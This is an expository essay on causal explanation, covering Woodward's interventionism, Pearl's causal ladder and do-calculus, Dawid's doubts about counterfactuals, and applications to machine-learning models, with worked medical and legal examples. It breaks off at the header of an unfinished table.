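- An outcome depends on a factor if and only if some intervention on that factor would change the outcome.
- Associations do not by themselves settle what would happen under an intervention.

It follows that a complete and accurate list of associations may fail to explain the outcome.

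The pills do not explain Jones's case because nothing about it depends on them, which supports the premise that explaining means showing dependence. Some good explanations, however, seem to show independence. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and we explain this by saying that its starting position makes no difference. Elliott Sober has argued that such equilibrium explanations are not causal. But the resting place still depends on the bowl's shape, so denting the bowl could change where the marble stops. The example therefore does not refute the premise, though it shows that an explanation can also include what an outcome does not depend on.

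The premise that ties dependence to interventions should allow for combinations of interventions, because a single intervention can fail to reveal a dependence. Some traits, for example, have a genetic backup. One group of genes produces the trait in the normal animal, but if an experimenter switches that group off, a second group becomes active and produces the trait instead, so the trait doesn't change. The experimenter can show the first group's role by holding the second group inactive before switching off the first. Effects can also cancel out. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points directly and raises it by ten points through weight gain, giving the drug will not change the average. Its direct effect appears only if the experimenter also holds weight constant. Observers who recorded only doses and blood pressure might find no association at all, although the drug affects blood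 pressure in two ways.

A pair of equations supports the premise about associations. Let X be the fertiliser a plant receives, Y its leaf growth and Z its yield of fruit, and suppose that

Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V,

where U and V stand for unrecorded influences. Putting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, with W = 3U + V. A gardener could therefore replace the equation for Z with this one and predict exactly the same correlations among fertiliser, leaves and fruit. If the original pair describes the causes correctly, pruning away one unit of leaf growth costs the plant three units of fruit. If the rewritten pair does, pruning costs nothing, and leaves and fruit go together only because fertiliser and U influence both. A larger sample would not help the gardener choose, though one afternoon of pruning might.

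The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an example in his 2019 review of the book by Pearl and Mackenzie. Suppose red cars have more accidents per year than other cars. Other drivers may misjudge the distance of red objects, thrill-seekers may like red, or people who buy red cars may simply drive more. Only the first possibility is a reason to buy a car of another colour. Mileage data would help test the third, since the association should vanish if it is correct and one counts accidents per mile. But someone has to think of that possibility before knowing to record the miles.

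The conclusion is limited to what can be learned from associations alone. In a well-run randomised trial, the association between treatment and recovery is the effect of the treatment. We can interpret it that way because we know how patients were assigned to treatment, and that information is not in the table of results.

### Causal notions in the definition

All four conditions on an intervention use the word "cause" or something equivalent. An experimenter who tests a drug has to assume that the coin flip used to assign patients to groups does not cure anyone and that the comparison group gets the same attention as the treated patients. Critics conclude that the account is circular.

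Woodward accepts that he has not defined causation in non-causal terms. He replies that the experimenter can find out whether the drug affects recovery without knowing this beforehand, by using what she knows about other causal relations, such as those between the coin and the patients' health. Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of circularity, because do(x) leaves every other mechanism intact, apparently including any by which X affects Y.

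The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Woodward's interventionist account is not trivial, because it conflicts with rival accounts. For example, if a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of the death, because watering would have saved the plant. Philosophers who hold that a cause must transfer energy or momentum to its effect have to deny this, since nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

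These replies should satisfy anyone who knows some causes and wants to find others, but they do not help someone who has only a table of frequencies and no causal beliefs. Woodward does not suggest that anything could help such a person.

### Causes that nobody can change

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. There may be no physically possible way to move it that meets the four conditions, because any body massive enough to shift the moon would also pull on the oceans directly. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible. We can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would differ if the moon's pull were weaker and everything else stayed the same, and Woodward takes that to be enough.

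Race, sex and species are harder cases because it is unclear what changing them would mean. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have held that causal claims about factors that cannot be manipulated even in principle lack a clear meaning. One can write an equation in which being a kitten or a lizard determines whether an animal is warm-blooded, and Pearl's notation allows the variable to be switched from one value to the other, but no one has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten. Iranzo Ribera (2023), in *Possibilities for interventionist explanation*, examines what sort of possibility Woodward's account needs here, and the question is still open.

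A practical response is to replace the claim with one about something that can change. A biologist can explain why ravens are black by citing the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment, instead of saying that they are black because they are ravens. A researcher studying discrimination cannot change an applicant's race but can change the name on the application. The new claim is clearer but covers only how employers respond to a name, and someone who asked about race may have wanted to know about much more, such as schooling and where people live.

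### Maudlin's lamp

Maudlin's review praises Pearl's methods but disputes his ladder of causation. He asks the reader to imagine holding a precious lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around. You could let go of the lamp to swat the fly, but you foresee that the lamp would shatter, so you hold on. If you accept this, you must also accept that the lamp would have shattered if you had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can reason about interventions, the second rung, without being able to reason about counterfactuals, the third, and that Pearl distinguishes more rungs than there are.

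Pearl replied within days, in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*. He grants that one can express interventions as counterfactuals but denies that one has to. For averages over a population, one needs only a diagram of causes with the arrows into the variable one sets erased, and randomised trials can check the results. Conversely, he says, no statement with do(x) can express whether a drug caused Joe's death, and experiments alone cannot settle it.

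The two rungs look alike in the lamp example because everyone already knows how the lamp would respond to a fall. With the drug that lowers survival, however, an official may know the average effect without knowing how many of those who died without the drug would have lived with it. Evidence that answers one question can therefore leave the other unanswered. This justifies keeping the rungs separate, even though Maudlin is right that people who plan their actions usually think in both ways at once.

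### Bridges, strawberries and trained functions

A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. In Königsberg, nobody could take a walk that crossed each of the seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in 1736 that such a walk is possible only if at most two land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. Both look like explanations, but arithmetic and geometry do not seem to cause anything.

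In 1997 Woodward assumed that all explanation is causal in some broad sense. He has since allowed for non-causal explanations that answer what-if questions. In Königsberg one can intervene on the bridges, and demolishing any one of them would have made the walk possible, but the link between the layout and the walk is mathematical. In other cases no intervention is available. Physicists can show that stable planetary orbits are possible in three dimensions of space but not in four, although no one can change the number of dimensions. Michael Strevens maintains that the Königsberg explanation is causal, because the mathematics represents limits on where a walker can go. This is plausible for the bridges but much less so for the strawberries. If non-causal explanations exist, the premise that ties dependence to interventions holds only for causal explanation, but the premise that explaining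 means showing what an outcome depends on can still be true.

In 2022, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman applied Woodward's account to machine-learning models. On his definition, an explanation of a model's output must include a generalisation that roughly matches the model for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output. If a lending model rejects everyone who earns less than 30,000 and accepts everyone else, that rule meets the requirement, whereas a list of rejected applicants does not.

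Buijsman later argued in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that such models do not, strictly speaking, have causes and effects. A trained model approximates a mathematical function, and software is an abstract specification that many different computers can run. Electrical signals in a particular chip cause one another, but people who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the function, whichever chip computes it.

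Most of Woodward's account still applies after this change of view. One can still replace an input with another value, whatever fixed it before, and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so that the new input can affect the output only through the function. One can also ask what would happen with other training data. For example, developers of facial recognition systems found that accuracy was lower for people with darker skin because the training images showed mostly light-skinned faces, and they narrowed the gap by adding more varied images. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations of AI systems by the intervention each one supports.

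The direction of explanation is harder to recover, as in the flagpole problem. Suppose a program calculates a pole's height as the length of its shadow times tan 30°. Mathematically, the equation works equally well in reverse. Buijsman gets the direction from the order of execution. Any computer that runs the program must have the shadow's length before it can calculate the height, and overwriting the result would not change what the user typed in. The shadow's length therefore explains the program's output, although it does not explain the height of any pole. This answer is sensible, but it takes the direction from physical runs of the program, where ordinary causation is at work. For someone who edits an input and runs the model again, the choice between Buijsman's two accounts makes no practical difference.

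They differ for explanations that do not concern any particular run. Suppose a disease is more common in women than in men, and a test estimates each person's probability of having it. Buijsman cites a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that any such test, outside a few special cases, has at least one of three faults. Its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, or healthy people of one sex get a higher average estimate than healthy people of the other, or people with the disease get a higher average estimate if they are of one sex than the other. The theorem explains why developers who remove one fault keep finding another, but this explanation does not get its direction from an order of execution. It still answers a what-if-things-had-been-different question, because a test could avoid all three faults if the disease were equally common in both sexes.

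## Counterfactual explanations of single cases

Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads, and the coin lands on tails. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use this bet to distinguish a general question from a question about a single case. In general, guessing tails instead of heads doesn't change your expected winnings, because either guess wins half the time. But on this flip, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. The general answer compares P(win | do(tails)) with P(win | do(heads)) and belongs on the second rung of Pearl's ladder. The answer about this flip is on the third rung because it also uses the fact that the coin landed on tails.

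Courts often have to answer questions about single occasions. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Their example is one woman, Juanita. If she is still deciding whether to take the drug, she needs to know how likely diabetes is with and without it, which she can learn from good data on similar women. Suppose instead that she took 80 milligrams a day for three years, developed diabetes and now asks whether the drug was the cause. Dawid and Musio point out that no unknown event remains whose probability one could estimate, since both her use of the drug and her diabetes are already known. She wants to know whether she would have diabetes if she had not taken the drug.

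### Infer, change, recompute

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes the answer from a structural causal model in three steps.

1. Abduction: use the evidence e about what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

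Predicting the effect of an intervention requires only the action and prediction steps, using the original probabilities. In the coin bet, your loss shows that the coin landed on tails, so you would certainly have won if you had guessed tails.

To evaluate a counterfactual, we use the evidence to infer the background factors, but we don't assume that the outcome stays the same. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy's death is a fact and somebody must have caused it. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the second sentence, we imagine the same day without Oswald's shot, and in that case Kennedy may or may not die.

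In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, resistant patients who take the drug live and all others who take it die. Of every 1,000 patients, 710 go untreated, and 483 of those die, of whom 10.5 are resistant and 472.5 are not. Would the patients who died untreated have lived if they had taken the drug?

Abduction gives the share of resistant patients among the 483 who died without the drug, which is 10.5/483, or 0.022. This is far below the population's 0.25 because doctors give the drug to most resistant patients and because resistant patients are less likely to die without it. Action sets X = 1 for all 483. Under prediction, the resistant patients survive and the rest die, so only about 2 per cent of these patients would have lived with the drug, or P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.022.

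The same steps work for the other three groups.

| What happened | Patients | With the opposite treatment | Share whose outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, died | 483 | 10.5 would have lived | 0.02 |
| No drug, survived | 227 | 202.5 would have died | 0.89 |
| Drug, survived | 215 | 64.5 would have died | 0.30 |
| Drug, died | 75 | 22.5 would have lived | 0.30 |

Of the untreated patients who survived, only 11 per cent would also have survived with the drug. Out of every 1,000 patients, 75 would live only with the drug and 225 only without it. A trial would therefore find an average effect of −0.15, a net loss of 150 lives per 1,000 patients. A drug that killed 150 patients in 1,000 and saved nobody would have the same average effect.

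Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors chose their patients well. That is right for the untreated patients as a group, but further evidence can reverse the conclusion for an individual patient. Suppose we learn that an untreated patient who died had hypertension. In this model only resistant patients have hypertension, so the drug would certainly have saved this patient. About seven of the 483 fit this description. For those without hypertension, the chance that the drug would have saved them falls to 0.7 per cent.

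### Necessity and sufficiency

Two of the shares in the table have names. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. If x is taking the drug, y is surviving and a prime marks the opposite, then

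PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y) and PS = P(y_x | x′, y′).

In the drug example PN is 64.5/215, or 0.30, so three in ten of the patients who took the drug and survived would have died without it. PS is the 0.022 calculated above. A related quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the share of the whole population, regardless of treatment or outcome, who would live with the drug and die without it, here 0.075.

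*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calculates each of these probabilities in two versions. The population version uses only the cause and the outcome, while the individual version also uses the person's other known characteristics, as with hypertension above. Anyone who quotes a probability of necessity for a particular person should therefore state which facts about that person were used to calculate it.

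The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ greatly. In a house fire, oxygen has a PN of 1, because the house would not have burned without it. Its PS is close to 0, because letting air into an airless house would rarely start a fire.

### Why this rather than that

A warehouse fire could not have happened without oxygen in the air, but a fire inspector does not report oxygen as the cause. One reason is that a why-question usually implies a contrast between what happened and some alternative. This idea is central to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his view, a why-question consists of a fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what sort of factor counts as relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate an apple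 rather than a pear.

Peter Lipton proposed in 1990 a rule for finding the answer. To explain why P happened rather than Q, cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose that a warehouse burns down whenever there is a spark and the sprinklers are off, so that

fire = spark × (1 − sprinklers).

| | Spark | Sprinklers | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| North warehouse, Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 1 |
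| North warehouse, Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South warehouse, Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fire in the north warehouse would not have happened without the spark, and it would not have happened with the sprinklers on. The equation does not single out either factor as the explanation. If the owner asks why the warehouse burned on Tuesday rather than Monday, the answer is the spark, because the sprinklers were off on both days. If an insurer asks why the north warehouse burned rather than the south one, the answer is that its sprinklers were off, because there was a spark in both. Oxygen explains neither difference, because it was present in all three cases.

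Lipton's rule also helps with improbable outcomes, which Salmon wanted to be able to explain. Few people with untreated syphilis develop the brain disease paresis, but nobody develops it without syphilis. Syphilis therefore explains why Jones has paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones has it rather than Doe, who had syphilis too. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts so few limits on relevance that almost any fact could explain any other. Lipton avoids this by requiring the answer to be a cause, so the contrast only selects among existing causes.

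Juanita has to choose a contrast before anyone can answer her question. Dawid and Musio ask whether she developed diabetes because she took 80 milligrams of Lipitor rather than 40, or because she took it for three years rather than two. The dose mattered in court, since the judgment found that Lipitor had not been shown to cause diabetes at 40 milligrams or less and left the possibility open only at 80. The outcome must also be specified. Everyone dies eventually, so asking whether an exposure caused a death means asking whether it caused death by a certain date.

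### Closest worlds and backup causes

Philosophers had a theory of counterfactuals before Pearl wrote down his three steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that David Lewis began his 1973 analysis of causation from the thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference". For Lewis, "if the spark had not occurred, there would have been no fire" is true if there is no fire in the possible worlds without the spark that are most similar to ours.

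If a counterfactual is judged by the worlds most similar to ours, its truth depends on what counts as similar. Kit Fine raised the problem in 1975 with the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started". A world in which Nixon presses the button but a disconnected switch prevents the launch looks much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war, so the sentence seems to come out false. Lewis responded with rules that give this later resemblance little or no weight. Pearl instead replaces the equation for the button and leaves the equation for the switch unchanged, so the war starts. This is simpler than ranking worlds, but it requires knowing the equations.

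Backup causes are a problem for any account on which a cause must make a difference. Suppose a second assassin will shoot only if the first does not. The first shoots and the victim dies. Without that shot, the second assassin would have killed the victim anyway, so the death does not depend on the first shot. Lewis's solution was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because once it is in the air the second assassin has already put his rifle away.

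There is no chain of dependence in another kind of case, which philosophers call late preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so no chain of dependence leads from her throw to the broken bottle. The probability of necessity is 0 because the bottle would have broken without her throw, yet Suzy clearly broke it. Joseph Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by keeping some of the actual facts fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. This matches most people's judgment that Suzy's throw was the cause, but philosophers still disagree about which facts one may keep fixed.

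### Dawid's objection

The calculations so far assume that someone knows the equations. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check assumptions about it against data, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. A trial shows how many patients survive with a drug and how many survive without it, but not whether the patients who survived with it would also have survived without it, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce the same trial results but imply different counterfactual outcomes for a single patient.

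Dawid distinguishes questions about the effects of causes ("Will aspirin help my headache?") from questions about the causes of effects ("Did my headache go away because I took aspirin?"). He holds that the first kind can be answered without counterfactuals, since a person deciding whether to take aspirin needs only the probabilities of relief with it and without it.

In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Dawid's article, Pearl argued that if the answer about the past headache matters, it must affect some later decision, whose results will test it. People whom aspirin has helped should be more likely than average to benefit the next time, and an experimenter can check this by following them through several headaches. The test works only if whatever made aspirin effective for a person stays the same between headaches. Dawid and Musio think such responses typically vary from one occasion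 to the next. Even if responses did stay the same, the proposal would not help with diabetes or death, which do not come and go like headaches.

Another reply is that data can limit the answer without determining it. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), Jin Tian and Pearl derived the tightest limits that a trial and observational records together allow without further assumptions about the causal structure. In the drug example, counting is enough to find a limit. Suppose an analyst has the records and a trial but does not know the equations. The trial shows that 250 of 1,000 patients would survive if everyone took the drug. These include the 215 who took it and survived, so the other 35 must be among the untreated. Therefore, the drug would have saved at most 35 of the 483 untreated patients who died, or 7 per cent. It might have saved none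 of them, since all 35 may have survived without it. The data thus support the third-rung claim that the drug would not have saved most of these patients.

The same data may be useless for answering a related question. Suppose a family wants to know whether the drug killed a relative, one of the 75 patients who took it and died. The trial shows that 400 of 1,000 patients would survive if nobody took the drug. Of these, 227 are untreated survivors, so the other 173 are among the 290 who took it. Those 173 may all have survived with the drug too, in which case it killed none of the 75, or they may include all 75, in which case it killed every one. The probability that the drug killed the relative could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, even though the trial shows that the drug is harmful on average.

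Structural assumptions can narrow the range of possible values for PN. Suppose headaches go away for 80 people in 100 with aspirin and for 50 in 100 without it. If aspirin never prolongs a headache, the 50 who would recover anyway are all among the 80. The other 30 owe their relief to the aspirin, so PN is 30/80, or 0.375. Without that assumption, the 20 who still have a headache after taking aspirin might all have recovered without it. In that case, only 30 of the 80 would have recovered anyway, and PN would be 50/80, or 0.625. Pearl notes that comparing trials with ordinary records can sometimes refute the assumption that a treatment never harms, but passing this check does not prove the assumption.

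This gap could decide a lawsuit. As *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains, a civil court treats a defendant as the cause of an injury if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. The threshold is therefore 0.5, which lies between 0.375 and 0.625. If the figures concerned an injury instead of relief, the plaintiff would lose under the assumption that the exposure never protects anyone, but without that assumption the data would not settle the case. Dawid's warning that conclusions may depend on assumptions nobody can check applies here.

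Courts nevertheless have to reach a verdict, and Dawid accepts that their questions need counterfactuals. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he calls some form of counterfactual logic apparently unavoidable for reasoning about the causes of effects. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says he has not been able to escape counterfactuals, "which annoys me". He still objects that they are partly arbitrary. Dawid and Musio give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by the companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, people would have smoked less and lived longer, and the longer lives might have cost the health services more. The states' claim seems to require a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer. No data can show which world is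 the right comparison, and Dawid and Musio call the choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". The court in the Lipitor case did not have to make such a choice. It found that the women in the two test cases had not established that the drug caused their diabetes, and Pfizer won.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of causal frameworks confirms Dawid's point that PN and PS depend on the joint distribution of a person's outcomes with and without treatment, which even a randomised trial cannot reveal. Wang and colleagues limit their review to interventional questions, noting that counterfactual ones typically need stronger and often untestable assumptions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which develops a mathematical theory of counterfactuals, also acknowledges that one cannot validate them against the world without assumptions.

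Experiments can answer some third-rung questions but not others. Yang and Bareinboim point out in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that an experiment can show how one diet would have affected people who would naturally have followed another. To do this, the experimenter has to record which diet each person was going to follow before randomly assigning one. They add that no experiment can measure the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

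Pearl and Dawid still disagree about determinism. Pearl assumes that you can always add background factors to a model until they fix every outcome. Dawid doubts that such factors exist in many cases. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) shares Dawid's doubt but rejects his view that counterfactuals are meaningless without such factors. He gives rules for calculating their probabilities in models that contain chance, provided that the model omits no relevant cause. This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't help Juanita much, since nobody has a complete list of the causes of diabetes.

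### Running the same case again

Dawid's objection rests on the fact that nobody can treat the same patient twice under the same conditions. Some systems do allow this kind of repetition. If a lending model rejects an applicant who earns 28,000, a clerk can enter the same application again with an income of 31,000. If the model is deterministic and the clerk has all its inputs, there are no background factors to infer. Running the model again carries out the action and prediction steps, and the output is what the model would have decided had the applicant earned 31,000.

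For such a system, the counterfactual question and the question about an intervention on this application have the same answer. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in a minimal example, where Y always copies X, the results of interventions determine every counterfactual. They also note that anyone who knows the full mechanism can simulate it.

Chance makes it harder to determine what would have happened in a single case. *What is a counterfactual?* considers a game that uses dice. To know what would have happened if a player had moved differently, one must know whether the die would have shown the same number. Software usually draws its random numbers from a deterministic generator, so a programmer who saves the generator's starting value can repeat the same draws. Beckers holds that people can have a causally complete model of AI systems because people built them, but he thinks one should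 usually ignore the generator as an implementation detail. His approach therefore gives a probability that a language model that picks its words partly at random would have answered differently, whereas rerunning the model with the saved starting value gives a single answer.

The exception covers the predictive model but not its target system. The clerk learns that the lending model would have accepted the application at an income of 31,000, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan with that income, because nobody can rerun the applicant's life to find out. A higher income might also have changed the applicant's savings and debts, which the clerk left unchanged. Software methods called "counterfactual explanations" search for changes to an input that would have altered a model's decision, and they can test each change by rerunning the model.

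## What observations and experiments leave undetermined

A clerk can rerun a lending model to see what it would have decided, but a doctor studying a drug's effects has only the records of past patients and perhaps the results of a trial. Bareinboim and colleagues prove limits on what such data can establish in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Informally, the three rungs of Pearl's ladder remain distinct for almost any structural causal model. Someone who knows every association may still not know the effect of an intervention, and even the results of every possible experiment may not determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Larger samples and faster computers do not remove these limits, because the theorem already assumes that all the probabilities on the lower rung are known exactly.

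### Same records, different effects

Suppose that half of 1,000 patients took a treatment, and that half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. Each combination of treatment and recovery then has probability 1/4. Treatment and recovery are not associated, so an analyst might conclude that the treatment does nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues give two mechanisms that would both produce these records. Each uses two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, as background factors.

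- Inert treatment: X = U₁ and Y = U₂. One coin decides who takes the treatment and the other decides who recovers.
- Helpful treatment: X = 1 if the coins match. Y = 1 if U₁ = 1, and also if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. The treatment therefore cures patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but their coins do not match, so in ordinary practice they never take it.

| In the records | Patients | Would recover if everyone took an inert treatment | Would recover if everyone took the helpful treatment |
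|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Treated, did not recover | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated, recovered | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 750 |

Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 1/2 under one mechanism and 3/4 under the other. The two mechanisms cannot be distinguished using the records, because they differ only in how the treatment would affect patients whom nobody has seen take it.

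The general proof that observations never determine the results of all interventions also relies on a rival model that produces the same records. If some variable in the original model affects another, the rival can use a single hidden factor that fixes every variable's value in advance, so changing one variable leaves the others as they were. In the earlier example of the drug that lowers survival, 442 of 1,000 patients survive under the doctors' ordinary practice. In the rival model, 442 would also survive if everyone took the drug, and the same number if nobody did. If no variable in the original model affects another, the rival adds an effect that ordinary practice never reveals, like that of the helpful treatment here.

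### Same trial, different fates

A randomised trial would distinguish the helpful treatment from the inert one. But in a pair of models that Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl, no trial can distinguish the inert treatment from another treatment that does have an effect. A coin flip again determines who takes the treatment. Patients with U₂ = 1 survive only if they take it, and patients with U₂ = 0 survive only if they don't. So the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. In a trial, half of each group survive, as they would with an inert treatment.

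A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway if the treatment is inert, but would certainly have lived without it if the treatment saves half of people and kills the other half. Both cases, and any mixture of the two, would produce the same records and trial results, so the probability that the treatment killed this patient could be anything from 0 to 1.

This pair is extreme, but a much smaller change is enough for the proof. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) starts with a population in which half the people would live with or without a treatment and half would die either way. If the population is 1,000 and ten people from each half swap the outcomes they would have without the treatment, the treatment now saves ten people and kills ten. As before, 500 people survive with the treatment and 500 without it, but the probability of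 necessity and sufficiency has risen from 0 to 0.01.

With more variables, more experiments are possible, and any of them might reveal the swap, so it must be chosen carefully. Bareinboim and colleagues do this for the drug example, using resistant patients who would die without the drug. Some of them would get it only if they had hypertension, and others only if they did not. The swap replaces five patients of each sort, out of 1,000, with five who get the drug either way and five who never get it. Whether an experimenter induces or prevents hypertension in all ten, five get the drug and live, both before and after the swap. But the number who would live both with and without hypertension rises from none to five.

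### What "almost never" means

Two models agree on a rung if every question on it has the same answer in both. For a given model M\*, a higher rung collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with M\* on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one. The formal version of the theorem is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero.

Lebesgue measure is the ordinary notion of length, area and volume, extended to any number of dimensions. It applies here because a finite list of numbers is enough to describe a model's probabilities on all three rungs, if the observed variables have finitely many values. In a model with a yes-or-no treatment followed by survival or death, a patient either would or would not take the treatment in ordinary practice, and would live in any case, die in any case, live only with the treatment or live only without it.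 That makes eight kinds of patient, and their shares are the coordinates of a point in space. Records and trials can determine every counterfactual in this model only if some of the shares are exactly zero, as they are when every patient lives only with the treatment. If one patient in a million instead lives only without it, records and trials no longer determine every counterfactual, because they leave open whether the one death with the treatment and the one survival without it belong to the same patient or to two different ones.

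Models with an exact zero lie on the boundary of the space and take up no volume, just as a line drawn on a dartboard has no area. A randomly thrown dart can hit the line, but the probability that it does is zero. Bareinboim and colleagues explain "almost never" in the same way, saying that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of having a collapse.

The word "almost" is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, since for every model there is another that produces the same observations but predicts different effects of interventions. The absence of a collapse means only that at least one question on the higher rung remains open. Other questions may have an answer, or at least a narrow range of answers, like the limit of 7 per cent on the share of untreated deaths that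 the drug would have prevented. The theorem also assumes almost nothing about the mechanisms except an order in which the variables arise, and scientists usually know more than that.

### Adjusting for the symptom

In the drug example, suppose the analyst's records include hypertension as well as treatment and survival. Resistance, the confounder, is still unrecorded.

| | Took the drug | Share who survived | Did not take it | Share who survived |
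|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension (237.5 patients) | 213.75 | 1 | 23.75 | 0.70 |
| No hypertension (762.5 patients) | 76.25 | 0.0164 | 686.25 | 0.3066 |

The analyst also knows that doctors choose whom to treat by looking at hypertension, and that nothing else that influences their choice affects survival. Among patients with the same hypertension status, then, who gets the drug is as good as random, and the difference in survival is the drug's effect. To find the effect in the whole population, the analyst weights each row by its share of all patients:

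P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

These are the results of the official's two orders, and the analyst has obtained them without an experiment. In the raw comparison of 0.74 with 0.32, the rows had different weights for the two groups. The table also suggests a better policy than either order. If doctors gave the drug to every patient with hypertension and nobody else, about 471 in 1,000 patients would survive.

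Statisticians call this calculation adjustment, and its general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z runs over the values of the variables adjusted for. It is an example of identification, which means showing that the available data and the stated assumptions fix a single answer. The assumptions here come from a causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In this case the arrows run from resistance to hypertension and to survival, from hypertension to the drug, and from the drug to survival. The diagram leaves out the numbers and the form of the equations. What it contributes is mostly in the arrows that are missing, such as one from resistance straight to the drug.

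An analyst can use Pearl's back-door criterion to choose which variables to adjust for. None of them may be an effect of the treatment, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path runs from the drug back to hypertension, back to resistance, and then forward to survival, and comparing patients with the same hypertension status blocks it. In general, holding a variable fixed blocks a path through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case the variable already blocks the path, and holding it or one of its effects fixed opens the path.

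For harder diagrams, one can use the do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995. It has three rules for rewriting expressions, where a and b are values of any further variables A and B.

1. Ignore an observation: P(y | do(x), a, b) = P(y | do(x), b), if X and B block every path between A and Y once one deletes the arrows into X.
2. Treat an intervention as an observation: P(y | do(x), do(a), b) = P(y | do(x), a, b), if X and B block every path between A and Y once one deletes the arrows into X and out of A.
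3. Ignore an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(a), b) = P(y | do(x), b), if X and B block every path between A and Y once one deletes the arrows into X and into A (except where A is a cause of B).

The adjustment formula takes three lines. With z for hypertension, ordinary probability gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

The drug does not affect hypertension, so the third rule of do-calculus turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Hypertension blocks the only back-door path, so the second rule turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). Neither resulting probability contains do( ), so the analyst can calculate both from records.

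The three rules of the do-calculus can sometimes identify an effect even when adjusting for a common cause is impossible. Suppose an unrecorded gene influences both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, which the gene does not affect. Records of smoking, tar and cancer are then enough to determine the effect of smoking on cancer. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so their association is the effect of smoking on tar. Adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar on cancer, and combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer. Researchers have also proved that the do-calculus is complete, which means that if a diagram and the available data determine the effect of an intervention, some sequence of the rules will derive it.

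### When the diagram is wrong

The do-calculus assumes the diagram is correct. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the calculation still produces a number, and you can't detect the mistake from that number. At least three causal accounts fit the drug records exactly.

| Causal story | Survival if everyone takes the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
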